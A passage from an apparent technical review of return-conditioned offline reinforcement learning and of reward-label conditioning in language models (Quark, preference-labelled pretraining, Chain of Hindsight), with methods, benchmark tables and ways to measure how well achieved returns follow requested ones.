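On the map, the value of the village is −1, so the new label for the bridge is $-1 + \max(-10, -1) = -2$. The label for the swamp remains −10, and the labels of the first journey don't change. When asked for −2, the model now goes over the bridge and down the road.

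The table shows scores in three mazes of increasing size, where the agent gets a reward only at the goal. The last column corrects for *discounting*. CQL gives later rewards slightly less weight, so its estimates are too low to replace many of the recorded labels unless the researcher discounts the labels as well.

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | QDT | QDT with discounted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
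| Small | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

QDT clearly helped in these mazes, although the corrected version needed a different discount for the large one. CQL's mistakes also affect QDT. On Walker's replay data, with all the reward moved to the last step, CQL overestimated the value of most situations. Because of the wrong labels, QDT scored 29.6, compared with 51.6 for the ordinary Decision Transformer.

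The user of QDT still enters a number, but each label now estimates what could have happened after an action with good play, instead of recording what did happen. On the map, no action at home has the label −11 any more, so a user who wants an 11 km journey can't request it. QDT therefore suits someone who wants the best performance better than someone who wants a practice opponent at a level of 40.

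### Simulating the missing attempts

Another approach is to generate the missing trajectories. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, train one model to predict how the environment responds to actions and another to imitate the recorded behaviour. They use the first model to simulate the imitator's attempts, keep those whose predicted returns exceed the best recorded return, and train a return-conditioned model on them. They report better results than earlier offline methods on several simulated robot tasks.

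On the map, an imitator would take the bridge half the time and the road half the time, so a quarter of the simulated journeys would combine the two. The training data would then contain examples to support a request for a return of −2. The method keeps only the best attempts, which removes the examples for low requests, but a researcher who wanted a range of levels could keep the other attempts too.

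Simulation doesn't help much when the behaviour policy makes good attempts extremely rare. In the game with two doors, an accurate imitator would press the good button as rarely as the recorded players did, so it would need more than 10 billion simulated games to produce one of the useful returns. Errors in the learned simulation may also make an attempt look excellent when it isn't.

### Choosing the best recorded request at every step

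Liu and colleagues' method, Reinforced RCSL, keeps the original labels and changes the request. An ordinary request depends throughout on the return that the user chose at the start. Reinforced RCSL instead requests, at every step, the highest return-to-go recorded in the data from the current situation.

Suppose every recorded traveller who left home took the bridge and then the swamp, while others started in the village and took the road. An ordinary request for −11 leads through the swamp. Reinforced RCSL also requests −11 at home, because that is the best return recorded from there, and takes the bridge. In the village it requests −1, the best return recorded from that point, and takes the road.

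The basic method, however, fails with the two original journeys. The best recorded return from home is −4, so the model goes over the hill and never finds the bridge. The method can switch to a better continuation when it comes across one, but it doesn't look ahead for one. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that looks several steps ahead, and prove that with enough steps it can find the best policy that the data support.

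In large tasks, few situations occur twice, so a second network has to estimate the best recorded return-to-go. Ordinary training would make it predict the average. Liu and colleagues compare two ways to push the prediction towards the top. Suppose 90% of attempts from some situation got 0 and 10% got 100. *Quantile regression* set to 0.95 estimates the lowest return that at least 95% of attempts don't exceed, which is 100. *Expectile regression* at the same setting squares the errors and gives underestimates 19 times the weight of overestimates. It predicts about 68, a return that nobody got. The setting has to be higher when good outcomes are rarer in the data. In a maze test where 10% of the recordings reached the goal, 0.95 worked with either method and 0.85 failed. When only 1% reached it, the researchers needed 0.99.

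Across nine robot datasets, the simple network's total score was between 491 and 524 when the request was fixed at 70, 90 or 110. Reinforced RCSL's total was 588 or 602, depending on the type of regression. Most of this gain probably comes from choosing sensible requests rather than from stitching, since using the best of the three fixed requests for each dataset already raises the simple network's total to 587. In two larger ant mazes, where a four-legged robot does need to stitch, both methods scored below 1 out of 100.

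Luck is also a problem for Reinforced RCSL. In the earlier choice between a safe return of 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of 1, it would request 1 and so take the gamble every time.

In this method, the program rather than the user sets the request at every step, so the user doesn't need to search for a good request but also can't ask for a level of 40.

### Requesting the highest average outcome

*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea for tasks in which the user names a goal. The policy receives an extra input, the probability of reaching the goal after a given action if play continues as in the recordings, with later arrivals counting for less. One network estimates this probability, and expectile regression then finds the highest value among the recorded actions. At run time the program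 requests that value, and the policy chooses the action that goes with it.

In one example, the data contain two journeys. One goes from the start through a junction to a dead end, and the other goes from elsewhere through the same junction to the goal. Going from the start to the junction has a one-half probability of reaching the goal, because half the journeys through the junction reached it. The only other action leads away from the goal and has a probability of zero. A model asked for a probability of one half therefore goes to the junction.

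This depends on the estimate of one half, which can't come from counting complete journeys because nobody went from the start to the goal. It requires treating everyone at the junction alike, wherever they came from. The network that estimates the probability learns from places that each traveller reached later in the same journey, so it has to generalize to get the estimate right. Lei and colleagues report that their method, in which the user chooses the goal and the program chooses the number, outperformed earlier supervised methods designed for stitching.

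### Removing the best attempts and then requesting them

A failed request for a return that nobody has achieved is hard to judge, since the return may be impossible. Pei and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the trajectories with the highest returns from a dataset and then requesting those returns. Some policy had already achieved them, so they were possible.

They used the replay data for Hopper and Walker. High returns are rare even in the full datasets. Hopper's best return is 3,192 points and its average is 467. They removed different shares of the top trajectories, trained each method on the rest, and requested a wide range of returns, both below and above the best one left. They ran ten attempts per request and repeated the training five times.

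Their own method, Doctor, combines a return-conditioned transformer with a learned value function that checks its actions. At each step:

1. The program draws up to 300 requests close to the return still needed, within 5% of the dataset's maximum on either side.
2. The transformer proposes an action for each request.
3. The value function estimates the return-to-go after each proposed action.
4. The program takes the action whose estimate is closest to the return still needed, then subtracts the reward and repeats the process.

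Pei and colleagues plotted the achieved return against the requested one, so a model that matched every request would produce a diagonal line. On Hopper, the Decision Transformer kept to the diagonal only where the data contained many similar returns, and it didn't reach returns above the best one left in the data. On Walker, removing just the top 5% of trajectories made the Decision Transformer much worse both inside and outside the recorded range. Doctor stayed closer to the diagonal on both robots, and on Hopper it continued to follow requests somewhat above the best remaining return.

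The team also tested QT, a transformer whose training pushes it towards actions with high estimated values. It still got high returns after the cuts but was poor at producing intermediate levels on request. A value function alone therefore doesn't make a model follow requests. Doctor uses its value function to find the requested level, while QT uses one to find the best action.

A further experiment shows how much Doctor depends on the check. The researchers removed the top 10% of Hopper's trajectories and varied the number of proposals from 2 to 300. The model followed requests poorly with two proposals and improved with more. This suggests that the levels above the best remaining return came mainly from the value function, which can combine information from different trajectories, rather than from the transformer's response to an unfamiliar requested return.

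Doctor is the only one of these repairs designed to make the return follow the request across the whole range. It can't produce returns higher than the task allows. If every proposed action has an estimate below the request, the program picks the action with the highest estimate, so any larger request has roughly the same effect. The task also limits how low returns can go. In a maze that rewarded the agent at every step for being near the goal, requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. Pei and colleagues point out that even an agent that stands still there gets a positive return.

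The evidence for Doctor's advantage on the cut datasets comes from tests on two simulated robots by the team that designed the method. Like the remedies for luck, Doctor relies on accurate value estimates.

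## Measuring whether results follow requests

A researcher who wants a practice opponent has to check that the model plays at about level 40 when asked for 40 and at about level 60 when asked for 60. *Tracking* is how closely the achieved level follows the requested level over a range of requests. A single good score can't establish tracking, and a single error figure can mislead because it depends heavily on which requests the researcher tries.

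### The procedure

The researcher should choose the requests before running the model. Evenly spaced levels between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded returns are a reasonable choice. A few requests above the best recorded return are also worth trying, but their results belong in a separate figure because they test extrapolation. Some levels inside the range may also be impossible. Pei and colleagues count a target as feasible in a given situation only if some available action has an expected return at that level or arbitrarily close to it. If one opening move leads to about 20 points and the only other leads to about 80, neither move meets a request for 50.

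The next step is to run many attempts at each request, from the same set of starting positions. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 30 attempts has a standard error of $15/\sqrt{30} = 2.7$ points, and averaging 100 attempts reduces it to 1.5 points. Training the model several times is also important, because two training runs on the same data can produce different curves.

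The results are plotted with the requested level on the horizontal axis and the achieved level on the vertical axis. A diagonal line shows perfect tracking, and a vertical line marks the best recorded return. It helps to plot individual attempts as well as averages, because a model that scores 0 in half its games and 100 in the other half averages 50. That average is on the diagonal for a request of 50, but the model is useless as an opponent at that level.

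The usual summary is the root-mean-square error. For $n$ requests $d_j$ with average results $y_j$, it is

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - d_j)^2}.$$

Suppose a model is asked for returns of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and achieves 35, 42, 50, 52 and 51. The differences are 15, 2, −10, −28 and −49, and the root-mean-square error is 26.5. A model that scores 60 whatever the request has an error of 28.3, so this measure barely distinguishes a model that partly follows requests from one that ignores them.

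Three other numbers measure how well results follow requests. The *mean gap* is the average result minus the average request. The *slope* of the best-fitting line of results against requests is 1 when results match requests exactly and 0 when results don't depend on the request. The *rank correlation* compares the order of the results with the order of the requests, and equals 1 if every higher request gets a higher result.

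| Results for requests of 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | Error | Mean gap | Slope | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 42, 50, 52, 51 | 26.5 | −14 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 28.3 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20 | −20 | 1 | 1 |
| 20, 40, 60, 60, 60 | 20 | −12 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

The last two models have the same error, but a user can correct the third by asking for 20 points more than they want, at least up to the highest level it reaches. No adjustment to the request will get the fourth model above 60.

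The numbers are related. The squared error is the sum of the squared mean gap, a part due to the slope, and the scatter around the line:

$$\text{error}^2 = (\text{mean gap})^2 + (1-\text{slope})^2 \times \text{variance of requests} + \text{scatter}.$$

For the first model this is $196 + 499 + 8 = 703$, so most of its error comes from responding too weakly to the request. Under the same formula, a model that ignores the request and always scores the average of the requested levels has an error equal to the standard deviation of the requests. This is about 29 for many evenly spaced requests between 0 and 100. Reports should include this baseline alongside any error they give.

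Rank correlation also has a weakness, because it ignores how much the results change. A model whose results rise with every request, but only from 50.0 to 50.4 overall, has a perfect rank correlation. With only five requests, results in random order would also have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 4% of the time, and the difference between 52 and 51 in the example could easily be noise.

Suppose the best recorded return in the example was 62. For the three requests below it, the error is 10.5 and the slope is 0.38. For the two requests above it, the error is 39.9. The overall error of 26.5 combines requests within the range of the data, which the results followed fairly well, with requests above that range, which they did not follow at all.

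Researchers also differ on whether to measure single attempts or averages. Pei and colleagues distinguish the error in an action's expected return from the error in one attempt's actual return, which also depends on luck. In a dice game, a model can choose perfectly for a request of 50 and still score 35 or 65. A user who needs each game to end close to 50 should measure single attempts, but averages are better for testing whether the model's choices fit the request.

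### Peak scores and tracking in the same study

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) contains the most detailed published comparison. It introduces a new method, Q-ALIGN DT, and compares it with earlier models on nine datasets from three simulated robots. For each dataset, Yang and Zhang requested returns at intervals of 100 points, which gave about 33 requests for Hopper and about 125 for HalfCheetah. They ran 30 attempts at each request and repeated the training five times. Scores are on the usual scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one.

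Decision ConvFormer replaces the transformer's attention with a simpler operation that combines neighbouring tokens. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer is an earlier attempt to improve tracking. QT, described in the previous section, is a transformer whose training pushes it towards actions with high estimated values.

| Model | Total peak score | Mean error, all nine datasets | Mean error, Hopper and Walker | Error, HalfCheetah medium | Error, HalfCheetah replay |
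|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 685.4 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 29.2 | 30.9 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 739.8 | 17.9 | 14.2 | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| Return-Aligned DT | incomplete | 18.6 | 12.1 | 25.2 | 50.2 |
| QT | 808.6 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 856.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 12.4 | 17.8 |

QT's peak scores are much higher than the Decision Transformer's, but it is far worse at following requests. Its mean error is 34.2, higher than the 29 a model would get by always scoring 50. On a Walker dataset that includes expert attempts, QT's error was 63.7. A model that always scored 110 would have an error of about 67, so QT seems to have scored near its best almost regardless of the request.

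Someone who wants the highest score would therefore choose QT over the Decision Transformer, while someone who wants a practice opponent would choose the Decision Transformer. One method can do well on both peak score and tracking, since Q-ALIGN DT had the best average on each. However, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer had smaller errors than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the three Hopper datasets.

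The peak scores and the tracking figures come from partly different models, because Yang and Zhang copied most of the other methods' peak scores from the original papers but retrained the models to measure tracking. They also compared scores at the end of training, when the totals were 664.6 for the Decision Transformer, 749.2 for QT and 828.8 for their own method. These gaps are similar in size to those between the peak scores, so the difference in models doesn't change the conclusion.

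Yang and Zhang designed both the test and the winning method, and they tuned the method separately for each dataset. Independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison to show how large the method's advantage is without that tuning.

### Did the data contain the requested returns?

Yang and Zhang found that the Decision Transformer's results on HalfCheetah barely changed with the requested return. Its errors of 29.2 on the medium data and 30.9 on the replay data are consistent with this, since a model that scored 43 at every request would have an error of about 30.

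But most of the requests on those datasets were for returns higher than any recorded in them. Yang and Zhang say their requests range from the minimum to the maximum return of each dataset, yet they list only one range per robot, which for HalfCheetah is −280 to 12,135. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these are the benchmark's reference scores for a random and an expert policy, which all of a robot's datasets share. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) lists the best recorded returns as only 5,309 in the medium data and 4,985 in the replay data. So about 55% of the requests on the medium data and 58% on the replay data were above the best recorded return.

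This greatly affects the error. A model that followed every request exactly up to 45, the best normalised score in the medium data, and then levelled off would have an error of about 24, not far below the Decision Transformer's 29.2. If it levelled off at 65 instead, its error would be about 12. Q-ALIGN DT's peak score on this dataset was 65.3 and its error was 12.4, so its advantage over the other models there reflects a higher peak score as well as a better response to requests.

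The other datasets give better evidence about whether results follow requests. On Hopper and Walker, almost all the requests were at or below the best recorded return, and the mean error was 8.3 for Q-ALIGN DT and 18.8 for the Decision Transformer. On the third HalfCheetah dataset, which includes expert attempts, the errors were 1.2 for Q-ALIGN DT and 19.8 for the Decision Transformer. Even so, a requested return below the maximum can be very rare in the data, as high returns are in Hopper's replay data.

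The range of requests tested can also reverse the conclusion about a method. "Return-Aligned Decision Transformer" reports an average error of 1.8 for its method on HalfCheetah's replay data, with requests inside the range of the data. Yang and Zhang tested a wider range on the same dataset and got an error of 50.2. The two figures use different scales and somewhat different error measures, but these differences can't account for the gap. A model that always scored 50 would have an error well below 50, and one that followed requests up to a score of 42 and then levelled off would have an error of about 25. The robot's score therefore probably fell steeply when requests went outside the range of the data.

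### Why a model ignores its label

A return-conditioned model learns to use the return only if it helps predict the recorded actions. Suppose the data contains equal numbers of strong and weak players, and in some position the strong players go left 90% of the time and the weak players 30%. Without information about the player, the model's best prediction is left with probability 0.6, which gives an average loss of 0.67. If the return reveals which kind of player it was, the average loss falls to 0.47, and this reduction of 0.2 is what trains the model to use the return.

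The difference disappears if the returns in the training data hardly vary. *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2022) describes the returns in HalfCheetah's medium data as forming a narrow bell curve. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) reports that they average 41 on the normalised scale, with a maximum of 45. This data contains almost no attempts that scored 10 or 30, so a model's failure to match low requests is no more surprising than its failure to match high ones.

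The difference can also disappear even when the returns vary widely, if the model has another way to tell good players from bad. If the player's weakness is already clear from the recent history that the Decision Transformer reads, the return adds little information. At run time, a few weak moves at the start could make the history look like a weak player's, and the model would then keep playing weakly whatever return is requested.

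A third possible cause is the network's design. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, studied a Decision Transformer trained on recordings of Ant, a four-legged robot. Returns in the recordings varied widely, yet the model performed at roughly the same level for every request. In most of their tests on this robot, it did much better than asked. The return-to-go that the program gives the model should fall to zero by the end of an attempt, but it fell in almost a straight line and ended far below zero.

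Tanaka and colleagues then examined the model's *attention*. At each layer, a transformer updates a token by taking a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. When the Ant model predicted an action, its first layer gave most of the weight to states and very little to returns. They argue that almost all information about the requested return is therefore lost as it passes through the network.

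Low attention weights on the return suggest that it has little effect on the model's actions, but a small weight on a large signal can still matter, and information can enter at later layers. A more direct test is to take recorded situations, change only the return in the input, and compare the model's action probabilities before and after. If the probabilities barely change, the requested return has little effect on the model's actions. If they change a lot but the scores stay the same, the request affects the model's actions but not how well it plays.

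QT's results also don't follow requests, but for a different reason. QT pushes towards high-value actions regardless of the return in the input, which works against any request for mediocre play.

### Giving the return more attention

Tanaka and colleagues' Return-Aligned Decision Transformer takes the returns out of the main sequence, so that attention is no longer split between them and the states and actions. It first applies ordinary attention to the states and actions alone, then brings in the returns in two ways.

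The first is another attention step whose weights all go to returns. Because the weights must still add up to one, the model can't avoid taking in some information from them. The second uses only the return from the same time step. A small network turns this return into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which change every state and action token $x$ as follows:

$$x' = (1+\gamma)\times\text{normalised}(x) + \beta.$$

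The researchers requested seven evenly spaced returns, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each dataset's returns. They trained three models per dataset and ran 100 attempts at each request on robot tasks, or 10 on Atari games. They measured the average absolute difference between the requested and actual returns, on a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100. A model that always scored 50 on this scale would have an error of 28.6.

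| Task | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 12.2 | 4.4 |
| Walker, medium | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| Ant, medium | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

Across the twelve robot datasets, the new design reduced the average error by about 45%. The paper's introduction gives 54.9%, but the detailed results support the lower figure. On the four Atari games, it reduced the error by about two thirds, mostly because of Qbert, where the Decision Transformer's average error was larger than the whole range of requests.

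The design's extra attention to the return label made almost no difference on HalfCheetah's medium data, where the label hardly varied. Tanaka and colleagues blame the extremely uneven distribution of returns in that data, and they think the other models' curves are flat because those models overfit to the most common returns.

When the researchers tested each of the two additions alone, the simpler one, the scale and shift, reduced the error more. On the Ant replay data, the error was 19% of the Decision Transformer's with the scale and shift alone, 42% with the extra attention step alone, and 15% with both. On Hopper, the corresponding figures were 59%, 93% and 36%. In a timing test, the additions made training about 28% slower.

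Making a model follow requests more closely can also raise its best score. With a high request on Hopper's medium data, the new design scored 93.7, while the Decision Transformer's published score is 67.6. If a model's actions don't change with the request, a poor score at the highest request may show only that the request didn't reach the part of the model that chooses actions.

Yang and Zhang had no part in designing this method, so their results provide some outside support for it. In their tests on the six Hopper and Walker datasets, its mean error was about 35% lower than the Decision Transformer's.

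### Penalising a response in the wrong direction

Q-ALIGN DT leaves the returns in the sequence and changes the training instead. It uses a value model that estimates the return-to-go after an action, written $Q(s,a)$. For each recorded piece of an attempt, training works like this:

1. The policy predicts an action $\hat a$ from the recorded returns-to-go.
2. The program adds the same random amount $\delta$ to all those returns, and the policy predicts a second action $\hat a^{\delta}$.
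3. The value model estimates the value of both actions.
4. If the return went up but the estimated value went down, or the reverse, the program adds a penalty of $|Q(s,\hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s,\hat a)|$ to the ordinary imitation loss, multiplied by a constant.

If $\delta$ is positive and the estimated value falls from 52 to 49, the penalty is 3 times the constant. If the value rises from 52 to 52.5, there is no penalty, even though the request may have gone up by much more than half a point. The penalty therefore enforces the order of the results but not their exact size. It also allows a flat response, since two identical actions have the same value. The imitation loss has to create the differences between levels by tying different returns to different recorded actions.

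For HalfCheetah, the random change $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 15,000 points, more than the difference in return between a random and an expert policy. The policy is therefore trained on requests far outside the recorded returns, where imitation alone gives no guidance. When Yang and Zhang cut the standard deviation to 500 points on the medium data, the peak score was 43.3, about the same as without the penalty. Every setting they tried from 1,000 to 50,000 points gave a score of about 65.

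Under ideal assumptions, including that the data contain every action in every situation, an extremely high request provably makes the policy choose the action with the highest estimated value, as QT does. This helps explain how the method can produce intermediate returns as well as a high peak.

The value model also has to estimate the value of better play than the recordings contain. If it learned only from the recorded actions, it would estimate how well an attempt goes when the recorded players continue it. Q-ALIGN DT instead trains the value model alongside the policy and assumes that the policy will continue with a higher request than the recorded one. Freezing the value model after its initial training raised the mean error on the three medium datasets from 9.2 to 28.0.

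Most of this deterioration occurred at low requests. The robots collapsed within the first few steps, so a request for 20 or 30 produced a score near zero. Above a certain threshold, they stayed up and their scores began to follow the requests. Yang and Zhang suggest that low returns come from many kinds of bad behavior with similar values, which makes the value model's guidance weak and noisy.

Their method also changes the network by mixing each attention input with those just before it. They tested this change and the penalty separately, and the penalty produced most of the improvement. Averaged over the nine datasets, the error was 21.4 for the plain Decision Transformer, 19.3 with only the network change, 12.8 with only the penalty, and 9.1 with both.

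A stronger version of the penalty, which rewarded the policy for widening the gap in value even when the order was already right, lowered the peak score from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker. Pushing the policy towards ever more extreme values probably took it into regions where the value model's estimates were wrong.

Yang and Zhang's theoretical explanation for the smaller error is much weaker evidence for the method than the experiments are. The bound on a model's shortfall from limited data grows with the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of possible policies. Requiring the right order rules out many policies, but with 10 request levels and 100 possible actions, this lowers the bound by only about 9%.

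The penalty also depends on a value model that can rank actions. The rank correlation between estimated values and actual returns was 0.94 on Hopper, but only 0.36 and 0.26 in two ant mazes with a reward only at the goal. Yang and Zhang list this weak ranking as a limitation for tasks with rare rewards.

### Choosing a speed by choosing a return

Yang and Zhang also tested whether a user could control the robot's speed in HalfCheetah, where the reward is mostly forward speed, so a lower requested return should produce slower running. They took models trained on the data that included expert attempts and gave them a new task, in which the robot loses points for deviating from a target speed. They did not train the models further and controlled them only through the requested return.

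For the slowest and fastest targets, they tried 40 requests each and kept the best one for each target. They set the requests for intermediate speeds by interpolating linearly between those two. This is a demanding test of tracking, because interpolation works only if speed changes at a steady rate with the request.

Q-ALIGN DT scored −142.3, where 0 would be perfect, while the Decision Transformer scored −764.6 and QT scored −824.6. Even with five trial requests instead of 40, Q-ALIGN DT scored −158.5. Three methods trained on the new task itself scored between −273.6 and −121.6 without example attempts to guide them, and one of these reached −38.6 with such examples.

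The results were less one-sided at higher speeds, where Yang and Zhang tested targets from 4 to 10. Q-ALIGN DT had the best average, but the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer did better at targets of 6, 7 and 8.

### A calibration curve with only three good points

A very small model makes it easier to see why a curve bends. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph trained a one-layer Decision Transformer on a grid where an agent has to reach a green square while obstacles move at random. Walking into a wall or an obstacle ends the attempt with a return of −1. Reaching the square earns up to 1, and less if it takes longer. An agent that survives without reaching the square gets 0.

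Joseph plotted the average result for each request to check that the model could imitate play of varying quality and wasn't simply a good player. The curve was S-shaped. The results were about right for requests of −1, 0 and close to 1, and wrong for requests in between.

No recorded attempt had a return between −1 and 0, so those requests were unfair. A request between 0 and 1 requires the agent to arrive after a particular number of steps, which is hard when the obstacles move randomly, and the data contained few low positive returns. Joseph therefore considered the model good enough to study. A straight line fitted to the whole curve would have had a reasonable slope but would not have shown that the model could reliably reach only three levels of return.

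The model produced those levels by switching particular behaviours on and off. At a request of −1, it avoided the goal but not obstacles. At 0 it avoided both, and at 0.9 it avoided obstacles and entered the goal. Joseph then replaced the output of one part of the network at a time with its average value. When one of the two attention heads was replaced, the model walked into obstacles at a request of 0.9. When the other was replaced, the model entered the goal from above at a request of −1, which the intact model did not do.

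Joseph presents this as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and a model this small may work differently from a large one. But the experiment adds a useful check to the curve by looking at what the model does at each level. For example, the agent could have earned −1 by walking into a wall, but it apparently never learned to. A user who wants a weak opponent may care a lot about how it loses.

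### Reading the curve

The shape of the curve narrows down what went wrong, but several causes can produce the same shape. The table gives a test to separate them. It also applies to models that write text, if someone can grade the results.

| Shape of the curve | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at a middling level | The recorded returns hardly vary, the recent history already reveals the player, or the network gives the return too little weight. | Check the spread of the returns. Then change only the return in recorded situations and compare the action probabilities. If they barely move, retrain with a shorter history or a stronger return input. |
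| Flat near the model's best score | Training rewards high-value actions at every request, or the data contain only good attempts. | Retrain without the value term, or add weaker attempts. |
| Follows requests, then levels off | The data run out, or the task allows no more. | Mark the best recorded return. If the curve levels off there, remove the top returns and retrain to see if the ceiling falls. |
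| Rises too slowly, with low requests exceeded and high ones missed | Luck or noisy grades have mixed different qualities of play under each label. | Grade some recorded attempts twice, or replay the same actions, and see how much the result varies. |
| Shifted up or down by a similar amount everywhere | The grader, the scoring scale or the length of an attempt differs between training and testing, or the program subtracts rewards wrongly. | Grade recorded attempts with the test's grader, and follow the return-to-go through one attempt by hand. |
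| Collapses at high requests | The network is extrapolating beyond its data. | Lower the request step by step, and see if the score recovers at a level that the data cover. |
| Collapses at low requests | Few recordings show stable but mediocre play, or a value model gives poor guidance there. | Find the step at which the attempts fail. Early failures suggest instability, not deliberately weak play. |
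| Jumps between a few levels | The data contain only a few styles, or the levels between them are impossible. | Plot single attempts at an intermediate request. Two separate clusters show that the model is switching between styles. |

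## Quality requests in language models

Return conditioning carries over to language models with few changes. The prompt serves as the situation, and the model's text is the action. A person or program grades each text, and the grade is added to the model's input as a special token or a short sentence. For example, a company might have ten thousand answers to customers' questions, each graded from 1 to 5. It trains a model to write each answer given the question and a line such as "grade: 2", then adds "grade: 5" to each new question.

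The loss is the same as before, summed over the tokens of each answer. As with the folded shirt, the grade usually comes only at the end, so the quality request stays the same for every token.

Adding a word to a text always has the same result, so luck affects the outcome only if the grader is inconsistent or the outcome depends on someone else, such as the other person in a conversation. Coverage is a bigger problem, because most prompts appear in the data once or twice and the model has to learn what good answers to different prompts have in common. But the model has probably already learned something during pretraining about what people call a good answer.

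### Quark's reward tokens

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used reward labels to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and an automatic toxicity scorer grades the results.
2. The program sorts all the texts collected so far by score, divides them into five groups of equal size, and gives each group its own token.
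3. The model trains on all five groups, with each text's token added to its prompt.
4. The model writes new texts with the top token in its input, and these join the collection.

During training, a penalty keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the original GPT-2. This protects fluency, but it also pulls all five levels towards the same behaviour. A stronger penalty made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic.

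In the main test, each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, compared with 3.5% for Quark and 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Quark's text was also more fluent than PPO's, as measured by *perplexity*, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. Quark's perplexity was 12.5, compared with 14.3 for PPO and 11.3 for the original GPT-2.

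Training on only the best fifth of the texts reduced the toxic share on a validation set from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the measured variety of two-word phrases fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in the top group. When the original model, rather than the updated one, wrote all the new texts, the toxic share was 18.3%. Much of Quark's success therefore comes from repeatedly generating new texts with the updated model, and a single round of training on a fixed dataset would probably achieve less.

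In their main tests, Lu and colleagues requested only the top level, but they also measured toxicity at the others. At every stage of training, toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best. The results therefore follow the order of the requests, but they can't be checked against a target, because a request for the "second-best fifth" doesn't specify an amount of toxicity.

The meaning of each token also changed during training. Toxicity fell at all five levels, presumably because the collection gained better texts, which made even its worst fifth less toxic. Someone who wants a fixed level of toxicity would have to measure again after each round which token produces it.

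Lu and colleagues point out that separate tokens let a developer delete the learned numbers behind the low-quality ones before releasing the model, so that users can't request those levels. They don't claim that this would remove the unwanted behaviour completely.

### Labels during pretraining

Quark starts from a finished model, whereas Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, added the labels during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens for three separate aims: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and following the official style guide for the programming language Python.

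An automatic scorer graded every sentence, or every line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, with no level in between. Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. The researchers requested only "good" when generating text, so their results don't show what a request for "bad" would have produced.

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining on labelled data. Discarding the low-scoring documents was the strongest alternative, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general abilities more than any other method did. Keeping the bad data and labelling it was useful, as in the experiment on 41 Atari games. For code, however, discarding bad files produced better style than labelling did.

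Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the labels could be introduced later in training. On the personal information task, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better. A model that got labels only for the second half of its training scored 0.0018, and one that got them only for about the last tenth scored 0.0023.

They then used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke bad text. After ten rounds, the labelled models still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores got worse with each round and did not level off. A likely reason is that hostile text nearly always follows certain kinds of prompt in the training data, so the model has seen few examples of those prompts followed by something good.

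### Labels written as sentences

A label can also be an ordinary phrase, which lets the model use what it already knows about the words. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) put two answers to the same prompt into one training example, with a phrase such as "a bad answer is" before one and "a good answer is" before the other. The model therefore learns to write the second answer after seeing the first. Since the two answers are often similar, the model could just copy the first, so the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

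Seventy-five recruited raters compared summaries of online posts. They preferred the new method to a model with a single label per answer in 42% of comparisons, preferred the single-label model in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The single-label model is the closest to ordinary return conditioning, so showing the model both answers seems to help. Raters preferred the new method in 45% of comparisons with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's preferences and then optimises the language model against it, and preferred RLHF in 31%. With smaller models, the new method did slightly worse than plain imitation of the good answers.

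Liu and colleagues requested only good answers in these comparisons. In a further test, they asked for a summary and then twice for a better one. Their model's summaries improved each time, while the RLHF model's did not. These requests asked for improvement without specifying a level of quality. They also never asked for a worse summary, so the test doesn't show that the model could write a mediocre one on request.

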